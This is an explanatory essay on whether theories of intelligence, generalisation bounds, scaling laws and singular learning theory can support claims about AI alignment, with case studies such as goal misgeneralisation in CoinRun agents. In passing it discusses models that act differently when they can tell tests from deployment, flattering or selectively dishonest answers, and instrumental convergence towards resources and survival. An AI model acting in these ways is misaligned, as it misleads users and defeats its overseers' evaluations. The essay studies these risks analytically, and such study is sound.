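# Is general intelligence understood well enough to support claims about AI alignment?

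## What would it mean to understand general intelligence, and which alignment claims need it?

General intelligence, as researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase, is competence across many kinds of task, including tasks new to the system. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Anyone who argues that advanced AI will stay under human control, or will escape it, makes assumptions about how intelligent systems learn, plan and come to have goals. The science behind those assumptions is young. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, but that researchers still poorly understand how these systems work internally.

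### Training and alignment

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what output the network gives for an input. A large language model is a very big neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its programmers write a procedure that adjusts the weights, rather than writing in rules of grammar or arithmetic, and what the model can do depends on the resulting weights.

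Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. The training program measures the model's error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce it, and adjusts the weight accordingly. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the old weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the step size. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

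Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human judges or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers often add software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps towards a goal, and they call the result an agent.

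Engineers wrote Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, by hand, so they can open any part of its code and see what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, point this out in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone with access to a language model can likewise read every weight, but nobody chose the weights to mean anything.

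*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, and sets aside the question of which human. The word "trying" separates alignment from competence. A model that gives bad medical advice because it lacks the knowledge has a capability problem, while a model that has the right answer available but gives a more flattering one has an alignment problem. Alignment is hard to engineer because developers cannot write an aim directly into the weights. They control the training data and observe the resulting behaviour. According to the paper, most alignment techniques work by changing that data, which shapes structures inside the network, and those structures produce the behaviour.

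### Defining general intelligence

Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made it exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a chess game or a game of guessing coin tosses. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because chess is only one fairly complex environment among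 infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this; they wanted a definition and left practical tests to later work. Their preference for simple environments is more contestable. They justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Any ranking of general ability still requires deciding which problems matter more, because the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about search and learning, implies that any two optimisation methods do equally well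 on average when every possible problem counts the same.

François Chollet makes that decision openly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he takes human-relevant tasks as the scope and asks how efficiently a system acquires skill within it. He argues that skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the rate at which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, with more credit for tasks that demand more generalisation, meaning the ability to handle inputs not met in training. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at an unfamiliar game, the one that needed fewer practice games is more intelligent.

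Chollet also gives a formula for how much generalisation a task demands. Let T be the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and S the shortest that performs well enough in later situations. The difficulty is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S, divided by the length of S. It is zero when T already suffices and close to one when T gives almost no help. Chollet also warns, in some tension with Occam's razor, that the simplest program that fits the past leaves out everything the past did not require, which a new situation may require.

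Neither definition explains where goals come from. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent aims to maximise a reward signal sent by the environment. Chollet assumes that the system seeks highly skilled programs, and writes that he does not try to model why it should. Alignment is about what a system tries to achieve, and a finished theory of intelligence in either sense could leave that open even if it predicted what the system is able to achieve.

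### Whether there is one thing to explain

A theory of general intelligence also needs something general to describe. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) place researchers on a spectrum between two positions. Realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence wherever it occurs, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence is a family of different processes, each of which makes sense only in the setting that formed it, and that there is no common scale for ranking them.

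Realists and pluralists interpret a desert ant's navigation differently. The ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that suits bare ground but would fail in a forest. A realist sees one approximate solution to a general problem, planning a path under uncertainty, which people solve by other means. A pluralist answers that the observer invented the "general problem", and that the ant and the human face different problems because they are different creatures in different places. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism, which is that if every successful adaptation counts as intelligent, we can no longer use the word to distinguish anything.

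Realists hold that a single theory of intelligence would cover brains, language models and machines that nobody has built yet, while pluralists hold that research can produce at most a set of local theories, each for one kind of system in one kind of setting. On safety, realists tend to worry about a single superintelligent agent and look for alignment principles that hold everywhere, while pluralists expect different dangers in different uses, each with its own remedy. More data of the usual kind may not settle the disagreement, because both camps already interpret the same scaling laws (measured formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation) as evidence for their own view.

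Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a common principle behind intelligence. Bee brains are specialised for hives and cannot build dams, but much the same human genes produced both the brains that chipped hand-axes and the brains that invented nuclear reactors. Evolution cannot have prepared those brains for reactors in particular, so they conclude that some reusable pattern must lie underneath. Chollet had already given the best reply, which compares intelligence to athletic ability. Human bodies that evolved for running on the savannah can also climb Everest and play basketball, and scores on different physical tests are correlated, much as scores on mental tests are. Yet the human body is not universal, since it would fail almost everywhere in the universe. Minds may be broad in the same limited way. For example, people are very good at finding short routes on a flat map but much worse at finding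 the longest route. The hand-axe argument is therefore good evidence that human intelligence is broad, but it leaves open whether one process underlies every possible intelligence.

The same gap appears in a public dispute from December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said human intelligence is specialised and only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. Hassabis said that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That may well be true, but a learner that needed a billion years for a task would not be general in practice. Hassabis's claim leaves open how much time,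 memory and data a learner needs, which is what Chollet wants to measure.

Whether people think AI has already reached general intelligence also depends on how they define it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes dropping artificial general intelligence as a goal and aiming for systems that can learn to beat humans at anything important humans do. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, argue that language models are already general intelligences, according to Erika Johnson's report for the university. Individual researchers can also be hard to classify. Oldenburg and colleagues class Chollet's puzzle test, ARC, as realist because it yields a single score, although Chollet explicitly rejects an absolute scale of intelligence.

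### Training, mechanism and behaviour

Even for one kind of system, "understanding" can mean several things. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares three ways of studying a neural network to physics, biology and psychology. The physics is the study of how the data, the network's design and the update rule together change the weights during training. The biology is the study of the mechanisms the network has learned. It includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain behaviour by the computations inside the network. The psychology is the study of what the network does, including its capabilities, personality and goals.

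Success in one of these sciences does not bring success in the others. A formula for how fast the error falls during training contains no term for honesty. Someone could map the mechanism behind a false answer without knowing why training produced it or whether the next model will have it. People also often predict behaviour well without understanding the mechanism behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that your mother predicts you better than the best formal models of the brain do. But her knowledge comes from long acquaintance, which nobody has with a model released last month or put to a new use.

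Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to emerge and think parts of it already exist, but they call present understanding "primitive" and research on mechanisms still largely qualitative. Researchers can record every weight and every step of training, which is more than biologists can do with a brain, but the networks are so complex that researchers still lack a short description of what all those numbers do together.

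### Which claims need which knowledge

Claims about alignment differ in how far they reach, and the knowledge they need differs with them.

A *tested-behaviour claim* is about how one model behaves in conditions like those it was tested in. Careful observation is enough to support such a claim. "This model refuses the harmful requests on our list" is an optimistic example, and "this model complies when users break the request into small steps" is a pessimistic one. Both can be true of the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that rephrasing or splitting a request still sometimes works.

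A *generalisation claim* is a prediction about how a model will behave in conditions unlike its tests. An optimist might say that an assistant that was honest in trial conversations will stay honest when it runs a company's accounts unsupervised. A pessimist might say that it behaved well only because it could tell a trial from real use, and will behave differently at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from deployment, which makes the pessimist's explanation possible but doesn't show how often good behaviour depends on that ability. Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress, two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so give different answers on new inputs. This problem is called underspecification. Choosing between the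 predictions requires knowing something about the mechanism the model has learned, or about which solutions training tends to favour.

A *method claim* is about a training technique instead of a particular model, and holds that the technique will keep working, or will fail, as models become more capable. One optimistic version is that people can use an aligned model to help align a stronger one, then repeat the process with the stronger model. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that this assumes alignment carries over between levels of capability. On the pessimistic side, Yudkowsky and Soares write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that scaling something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea. No one can test these more capable models because they do not exist yet, so both sides need a theory of how training shapes networks that stays accurate as the networks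 grow.

A *universal claim* covers any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built. The best-known pessimistic example is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and survival. An optimistic example comes from LeCun, who has argued, according to The Decoder, that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than they are. His better-known remark, that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things, is much weaker, because one intelligent system with no wish to dominate would prove it even if every other system had that wish.

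Only universal claims about alignment need a theory of general intelligence itself, and pluralists think no theory could support them. Knowledge of one model or one family of training methods would be enough for the other claims.

A theory supports a claim about alignment if it meets three conditions:

1. Its assumptions hold for the system in question.
2. It predicts the property at issue, such as honesty or the pursuit of power, and not merely something nearby.
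3. Someone has checked that prediction against real systems.

Simon and colleagues ask for much the same from a theory of deep learning. They think it should make predictions that experiments can test and state where it stops applying. These conditions are the same for optimistic and pessimistic claims. A claim that fails them may still be true, but it needs other support.

Developers have checked scaling laws on models of the relevant kind and use them to forecast prediction error before a training run. But citing a scaling law as a reason to expect the next model to be honest fails the second condition, because prediction error doesn't measure honesty. Proofs about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, already have trouble with the first condition. The proofs are valid, and AIXI would score the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure, but no computer can run it.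 A proof about AIXI can support a claim about a trained model only if someone shows that the model resembles AIXI in the respects the proof relies on.

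## Does learning theory explain why large neural networks generalise?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones. If it explained this for large neural networks, it would be the natural basis for claiming that a model that behaved well in training will keep doing so. For decades, its practical lesson was to keep models small, because a model with too much freedom can match its training data by luck. But developers now build networks with billions of weights, and the bigger ones usually predict new data better.

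### The classical bound

Suppose a training method picks one rule, or hypothesis, from a finite set H. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is one hypothesis. The training error is the share of the n training examples that the chosen hypothesis gets wrong, and the true error is its probability of getting a new example wrong. If all examples come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

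true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its training error is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of this average understating the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But a training method picks its hypothesis after the data come in, and may pick one whose training error is low by chance. The proof therefore bounds the chance that any hypothesis in H has a training error more than t below its true error. That chance is at most the sum of the chances for each hypothesis, which is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this last expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

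The bound applies to real networks because computers store each weight with limited precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. A network with one million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With δ at 0.05, the other term is about 3. Dividing their sum by 2n, which is 100,000 for 50,000 training images, and taking the square root gives a bound of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing, and statisticians call it vacuous. It would take about 11 million images to bring the bound below 1, and about 1.1 billion to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points.

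Yet networks of this size generalise well after training on 50,000 images. The count may be misleading, because training might reach only a small, well-behaved part of H.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment that ruled out this possibility. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained standard image networks on the result. The random labels had no relation to the images, but the networks fitted them anyway. One network, with about 1.65 million weights, matched the label of every training image, whether the labels were true or random. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet,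 a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories, although the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the task.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same network in the same way on the same number of CIFAR-10 images, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. Any explanation that depends only on the network, the training procedure and the number of images has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it can't account for the small one. The standard methods for preventing overfitting (fitting noise along with the pattern) don't explain the small gap either. Using two of them together raised test accuracy from about 86% to 89%, so most of the network's success doesn't depend on them.

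None of this contradicts the theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical guarantee covers every possible source of data, including the worst one, and that a network may do well on photographs without any such guarantee.

Double descent is a second surprise. In the textbook account, test error falls as a model grows and captures real patterns, then rises as it starts to capture noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that in 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues enlarged several kinds of model past the size at which they fit the training data perfectly, and test error fell a second time, even below its earlier minimum. A model only just big enough to fit every example, noise included, can do so in few ways, and the fit is usually contorted. A much bigger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training can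 settle on a smoother fit. Other researchers have objected that the second descent disappears for some simpler methods if one measures a model's size by its effective number of parameters, but they did not test deep networks.

### Wilson's reply

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that older, less fashionable theory explains all of this, and that none of it is special to neural networks. He relies on the idea of a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A hard bias removes hypotheses from H, while a soft one keeps them all but favours some.

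Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, which can pass through almost any set of points. He adds a penalty that doubles with each higher power, so the fitting procedure uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. The polynomial then follows the underlying curve if there is one, but can still fit pure noise. Zhang and colleagues found this same behaviour puzzling in neural networks.

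The matching theorem replaces the count of hypotheses with a weighting. Before looking at the data, someone assigns each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The same proof gives the bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, and equal prior weights give the classical result. If hypotheses with short descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly ln 2 times the size in bits of the trained network's compressed file. A network with millions of parameters can therefore have a useful bound if its file compresses well. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the error of such a network on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. The approach also separates the two cases in the random-label experiment, because a network that has memorised random labels has to store them, so its file stays large and its bound is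 vacuous.

But the compression has to be drastic. With 50,000 images, the simple form of the bound guarantees a gap of at most ten points only if the network can be described in about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes. To get descriptions that short, researchers have confined the weights to a small subspace of all possible settings. Wilson argues that these restricted networks often perform nearly as well as the originals.

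Sterkenburg and colleagues have a deeper objection, which is that they know of no theorem that ties simplicity as such to generalisation. The classical theory gives stronger guarantees for a smaller set of hypotheses, whether or not its members are individually simple. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of the one network that training selects, but how short a description is depends on the language it is written in. Wilson's bound is a valid theorem, but it holds for any weighting fixed in advance, including one that favours convoluted networks. On the choice of language, he replies that translating between two programming languages adds at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. That reply works for language models but not for a network trained on 50,000 images, because by the same formula one extra kilobyte is enough on its own to allow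 a gap of about 24 points.

Compression bounds can certify that a trained network will generalise, but they do not explain why training on natural data produces networks that compress. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He offers as a clue an experiment in which researchers sampled weights at random until they found a network with low training error. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained in the usual way. If that holds broadly, then among solutions that fit the training data, those that generalise take up more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, and the training algorithm explains less of why networks generalise.

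### What the bounds cover in language models

Early generalisation bounds for language models treated each document as one example. Models have hundreds of times more weights than there are documents, so to get informative bounds, researchers had to compress the models until they wrote badly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead treats each token as an example. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. This approach gives informative bounds for models people actually use, up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

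Finzi, Kapoor, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tightened the method in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and worked through a typical case. They measured prediction error in nats, a unit of surprise. Guessing blindly among 50,000 tokens gives an error of about 11 nats. The model's training error was about 2 nats per token, and the bound allowed its expected error on new text to be about 1.8 nats higher. That rules out a model that has only memorised its training text, but still allows an error nearly twice the training error. They also found that the gap between the two errors should shrink as models grow, because the error varies less from token to token and the model stores less information per weight.

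This bound covers only how well the model would do if the next token after each passage of the training text were drawn afresh. It does not cover new documents or users' requests. Even the ordinary bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, whereas claims that alignment will generalise are usually about a change of source, such as an assistant moving from trial conversations to a company's accounts. The bounds also concern averages, so a guarantee that is loose by several percentage points cannot distinguish an assistant that lies in one conversation in 10,000 from one that never lies. Underspecification remains a problem too, since two networks with the same training error and file size get the same guarantee.

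### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues accept that networks favour simple functions, but they think only a study of the training process can show how this preference arises. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict the typical course of training rather than provide worst-case guarantees, and they offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Singular learning theory, a related programme, tries to explain the preference through the geometry of the error surface.

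Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. The equations for a network with no non-linear steps show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and real networks often do something similar. Infinitely wide networks are also easier to analyse than finite ones. Their internal representations either stay almost as they were at the random start or change to suit the data, depending on how the designer scales the initial weights. The remaining evidence consists of simple laws found by measurement, progress in understanding training settings, and regularities that recur across very different systems. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Researchers have also reported that the internal representations of language and vision models grow more alike as the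 models improve, although later work found that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

Two of these results are precise enough to be worth following in detail.

The edge of stability is a regularity in how curved the error surface, the training error as a function of the network's weights, becomes during training. Sharpness is the surface's curvature in the direction where it curves most. In a simple bowl with error ½aθ², where a is the curvature and θ a single weight, one training step with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηa). If η is 0.01 and a is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. If a is 250, the factor is −1.5, and each step lands further away. The boundary is at a = 2/η, here 200. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and found that, for each learning rate they tried,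 sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there, although one would expect a sensible training run to stay well below it.

Training does not diverge at that point, because a real error surface is not a perfect bowl. Later work, which Simon and colleagues summarise, showed that the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near the boundary. Researchers can now closely predict the path of the weights with equations that add a penalty for curvature. But these experiments computed each step from the whole training set, while developers of language models use small random batches and more elaborate update rules, which the theory does not yet fully cover. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and its effect on what a network learns is also an open question.

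The other result makes it less expensive to choose the learning rate for a large network. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so the value that suits a small trial network is wrong for the large one, and searching at full size is very expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, such as η = η₀ × width^c for the learning rate, and worked out which exponents keep training useful as the width goes to infinity. When training neither explodes nor stalls, the network's internal features either freeze or keep adapting to the data. Choosing the exponents that keep features adapting also makes the best η₀ nearly the same at every width. When they trained language models of different widths on Wikipedia text, the best η₀ barely changed, so they could find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

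This has the form of a successful method claim, since a rule worked out on small models still works on larger ones. The proof concerns infinite width, so it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people use. The setting that transfers is the one that gives the lowest prediction error, so a developer who also wanted to know whether a fix for dishonesty carries over from a small model to a large one would need a separate experiment.

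Simon and colleagues still call understanding of neural networks primitive, because training methods were found through trial and error and theory plays little part in daily practice. Some sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the phenomena worth explaining are recent, that many more people now study them, and that the major sciences also took decades. Other sceptics think language models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of a whole model will take considerable time, and place their near-term hopes in local theories of single components. They agree that a theory of training would also need a theory of the structure in data. They add that even if AI systems work all this out before people do, human experts will probably stay involved, and anyone who wants to oversee AI will need a theory that people can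 read.

Another objection bears directly on alignment. Sceptics say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that equations about weights cannot show it. Simon and colleagues agree that a model's personality and goals are the furthest removed from their physics of training, and they look to research on circuits and features inside trained networks to connect the two.

### Scaling laws

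The best-known empirical law in the field predicts how a language model's error falls as developers spend more on it. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, known as the Chinchilla law after an experimental DeepMind model:

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

R is the average error in predicting the next token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. If α were 0.3, ten times as many weights would halve the second term and leave the other two unchanged. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. The best balance is about 20 tokens per weight, so a developer with 100 times the computation should use about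 ten times as many weights and ten times as much text.

The law has held over many orders of magnitude, which makes it one of the most dependable predictions about future models. But it is a curve fitted to observed results, and Simon and colleagues admit that no existing framework can robustly predict its exponents in advance from the data and the network's design. Without a theory that explains the exponents, there is little basis for predicting when the law might stop holding.

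The quantity it predicts is also an average over every token in the text. If a skill affects one token in a million, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at it without a noticeable change in the average error. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the average can follow a smooth curve while scores on particular tasks rise steadily, level off or get worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same average error tend to have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. This holds only while the mix of training text stays the same, and even then the link between error and ability is not always predictable.

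### Sudden abilities and attempts to forecast them

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller language models scored at about chance level and larger ones did far better, and called these abilities emergent. Researchers could not have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

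A model's underlying skill can improve steadily while a graph of its correct answers looks flat and then rises sharply. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, answers correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

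Schaeffer's argument suggests that small models often show measurable signs of what larger ones will do, which helps forecasting. It is less reassuring about risk, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack on a computer system may fail at any step. Someone watching for a dangerous ability would have to pick the right gradual measure beforehand and know at what level the ability becomes usable.

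Recent forecasting work tries to predict task scores more directly from the computation used in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys several approaches. Some researchers predict the average error first and then the task score from it, while others pick out the tasks that behave predictably. In controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple formula based on training computation. Hu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to extend the curves, using published snapshots of open models. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for the standard formula, and it also worked on kinds of model and task absent from its training data. This is real progress in predicting abilities, but it adds little to our understanding of them, because the forecast now comes from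 a second network that would also need explaining.

All of these forecasts concern tasks with a correct answer. Dispositions such as honesty are harder to predict from the average error, because training text includes both honest and dishonest writing, and a model lowers its error by predicting both. A better predictor could produce either kind more convincingly. Developers try to control which kind users get through further training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that this later training makes models with similar amounts of computation differ widely even in their abilities.

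## Can anyone predict which rules and values training will instil?

Several solutions can fit the same training data, so predicting a model's values requires predicting which solution training will produce. The simplest cases are video games, where the programmers know exactly what they rewarded and can change the game after training to find out what the agent learned.

### The agent that ran past the coin

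In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural-network agents to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent acts as capably in new conditions as before but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

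The reward was correct, but the training data underspecified the goal because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level.

The agent might have learned to seek the wall beside the coin rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin.

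A success rate alone could have hidden all this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for partial success. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the trained agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, it would be wrong to say that the agent preferred the wall to the coin, since it had never learned to detect the coin.

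More varied training helps, but it is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

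They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the inductive bias of the network and the training method, and the researchers discovered it by running the test. Their rule of thumb is that training tends to find stand-ins that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or bring reward more often. To make forecasts from this rule, one would need to measure simplicity and know how strongly training favours it over accuracy.

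### How simplicity trades against accuracy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, does both of these things for an idealised learner. This learner is Bayesian, which means that it does not settle on one setting of the weights, as ordinary training does, but gives every possible setting a probability and updates the probabilities as examples come in. After n examples, the probability of a region U of possible weights is proportional to

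Z(U) = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U

Here φ(w) is the probability of the weights w before any data, and L(w) is their average error on the examples.

Suppose the best solution in U is u, with error L(u). It contributes a factor of e^(−nL(u)), and the rest depends on how much room there is around it. Weights whose error exceeds L(u) by much more than 1/n add almost nothing, so the integral roughly measures the volume of weights that stay within 1/n of the best. With a single weight θ and an excess error of θ², that means values of θ up to n^(−1/2). If the excess error is θ⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and θ can go up to n^(−1/4), which is a wider range. In general the volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is a measure of complexity: a solution that stays good under many small changes to the weights has a low λ. Taking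 logarithms gives

ln Z(U) ≈ −nL(u) − λ(u) ln n

Now compare u with a solution v in another region, V. Let u be simpler and v more accurate, with ΔL for the difference in error and Δλ for the difference in complexity, both positive. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution:

ln(odds) ≈ Δλ ln n − n ΔL

The learner therefore prefers the simpler, less accurate solution as long as n / ln n is smaller than Δλ / ΔL. If the complexity difference is 50 and the error difference is 0.001, Δλ / ΔL is 50,000, and the learner switches to the accurate solution at about 671,000 examples. The change is abrupt, with odds of about e^476 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 100,000 examples and about e^309 to 1 in favour of the accurate one at a million.

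Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment by letting u stand for a shortcut and v for the behaviour the developers intended. People's values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that gets most cases right may be much simpler than one that gets them all right. Even if the training data single out the intended behaviour as the best solution, a finite amount of data may leave the learner with the shortcut. The shortcut can last longer if it fails only in rare situations. An error difference of 0.001 could mean that the intended rule does better by one unit of error on one example in a thousand. If the situation came up only once in a million examples, the flip from u to v would not happen until about a billion examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often shrink finished models to run on phones or robots, which sacrifices accuracy for simplicity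 and may also favour the shortcut.

The formula doesn't determine which solution is simpler, though. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it reasonable to expect aligned behaviour to be more complex than some shortcut, but they have not measured this. If honesty required fewer rules than selective lying, the same mathematics would favour honesty.

### A test on small transformers

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues looked for this trade-off in real networks. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with 2.65 million weights each. Every training sequence contained 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, connected by a hidden rule plus noise, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The rules came from a fixed set, and the researchers varied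 its size, M, from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network on an unlimited supply of rules.

A network can solve this task in two ways. It can memorise the M rules and work out which one fits the current sequence. This is the most accurate method on the training rules, but it fails on new ones. Or it can estimate the rule from scratch for each sequence using ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which is slightly less accurate on the training rules but works on any rule.

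With up to 128 rules, the networks ended up close to memorisation, and with 362 or more they ended up close to regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, the networks first moved towards regression and became better at unfamiliar rules, then drifted to memorisation and became worse at them. A developer who watched only the training error would have thought the networks were still improving during the drift.

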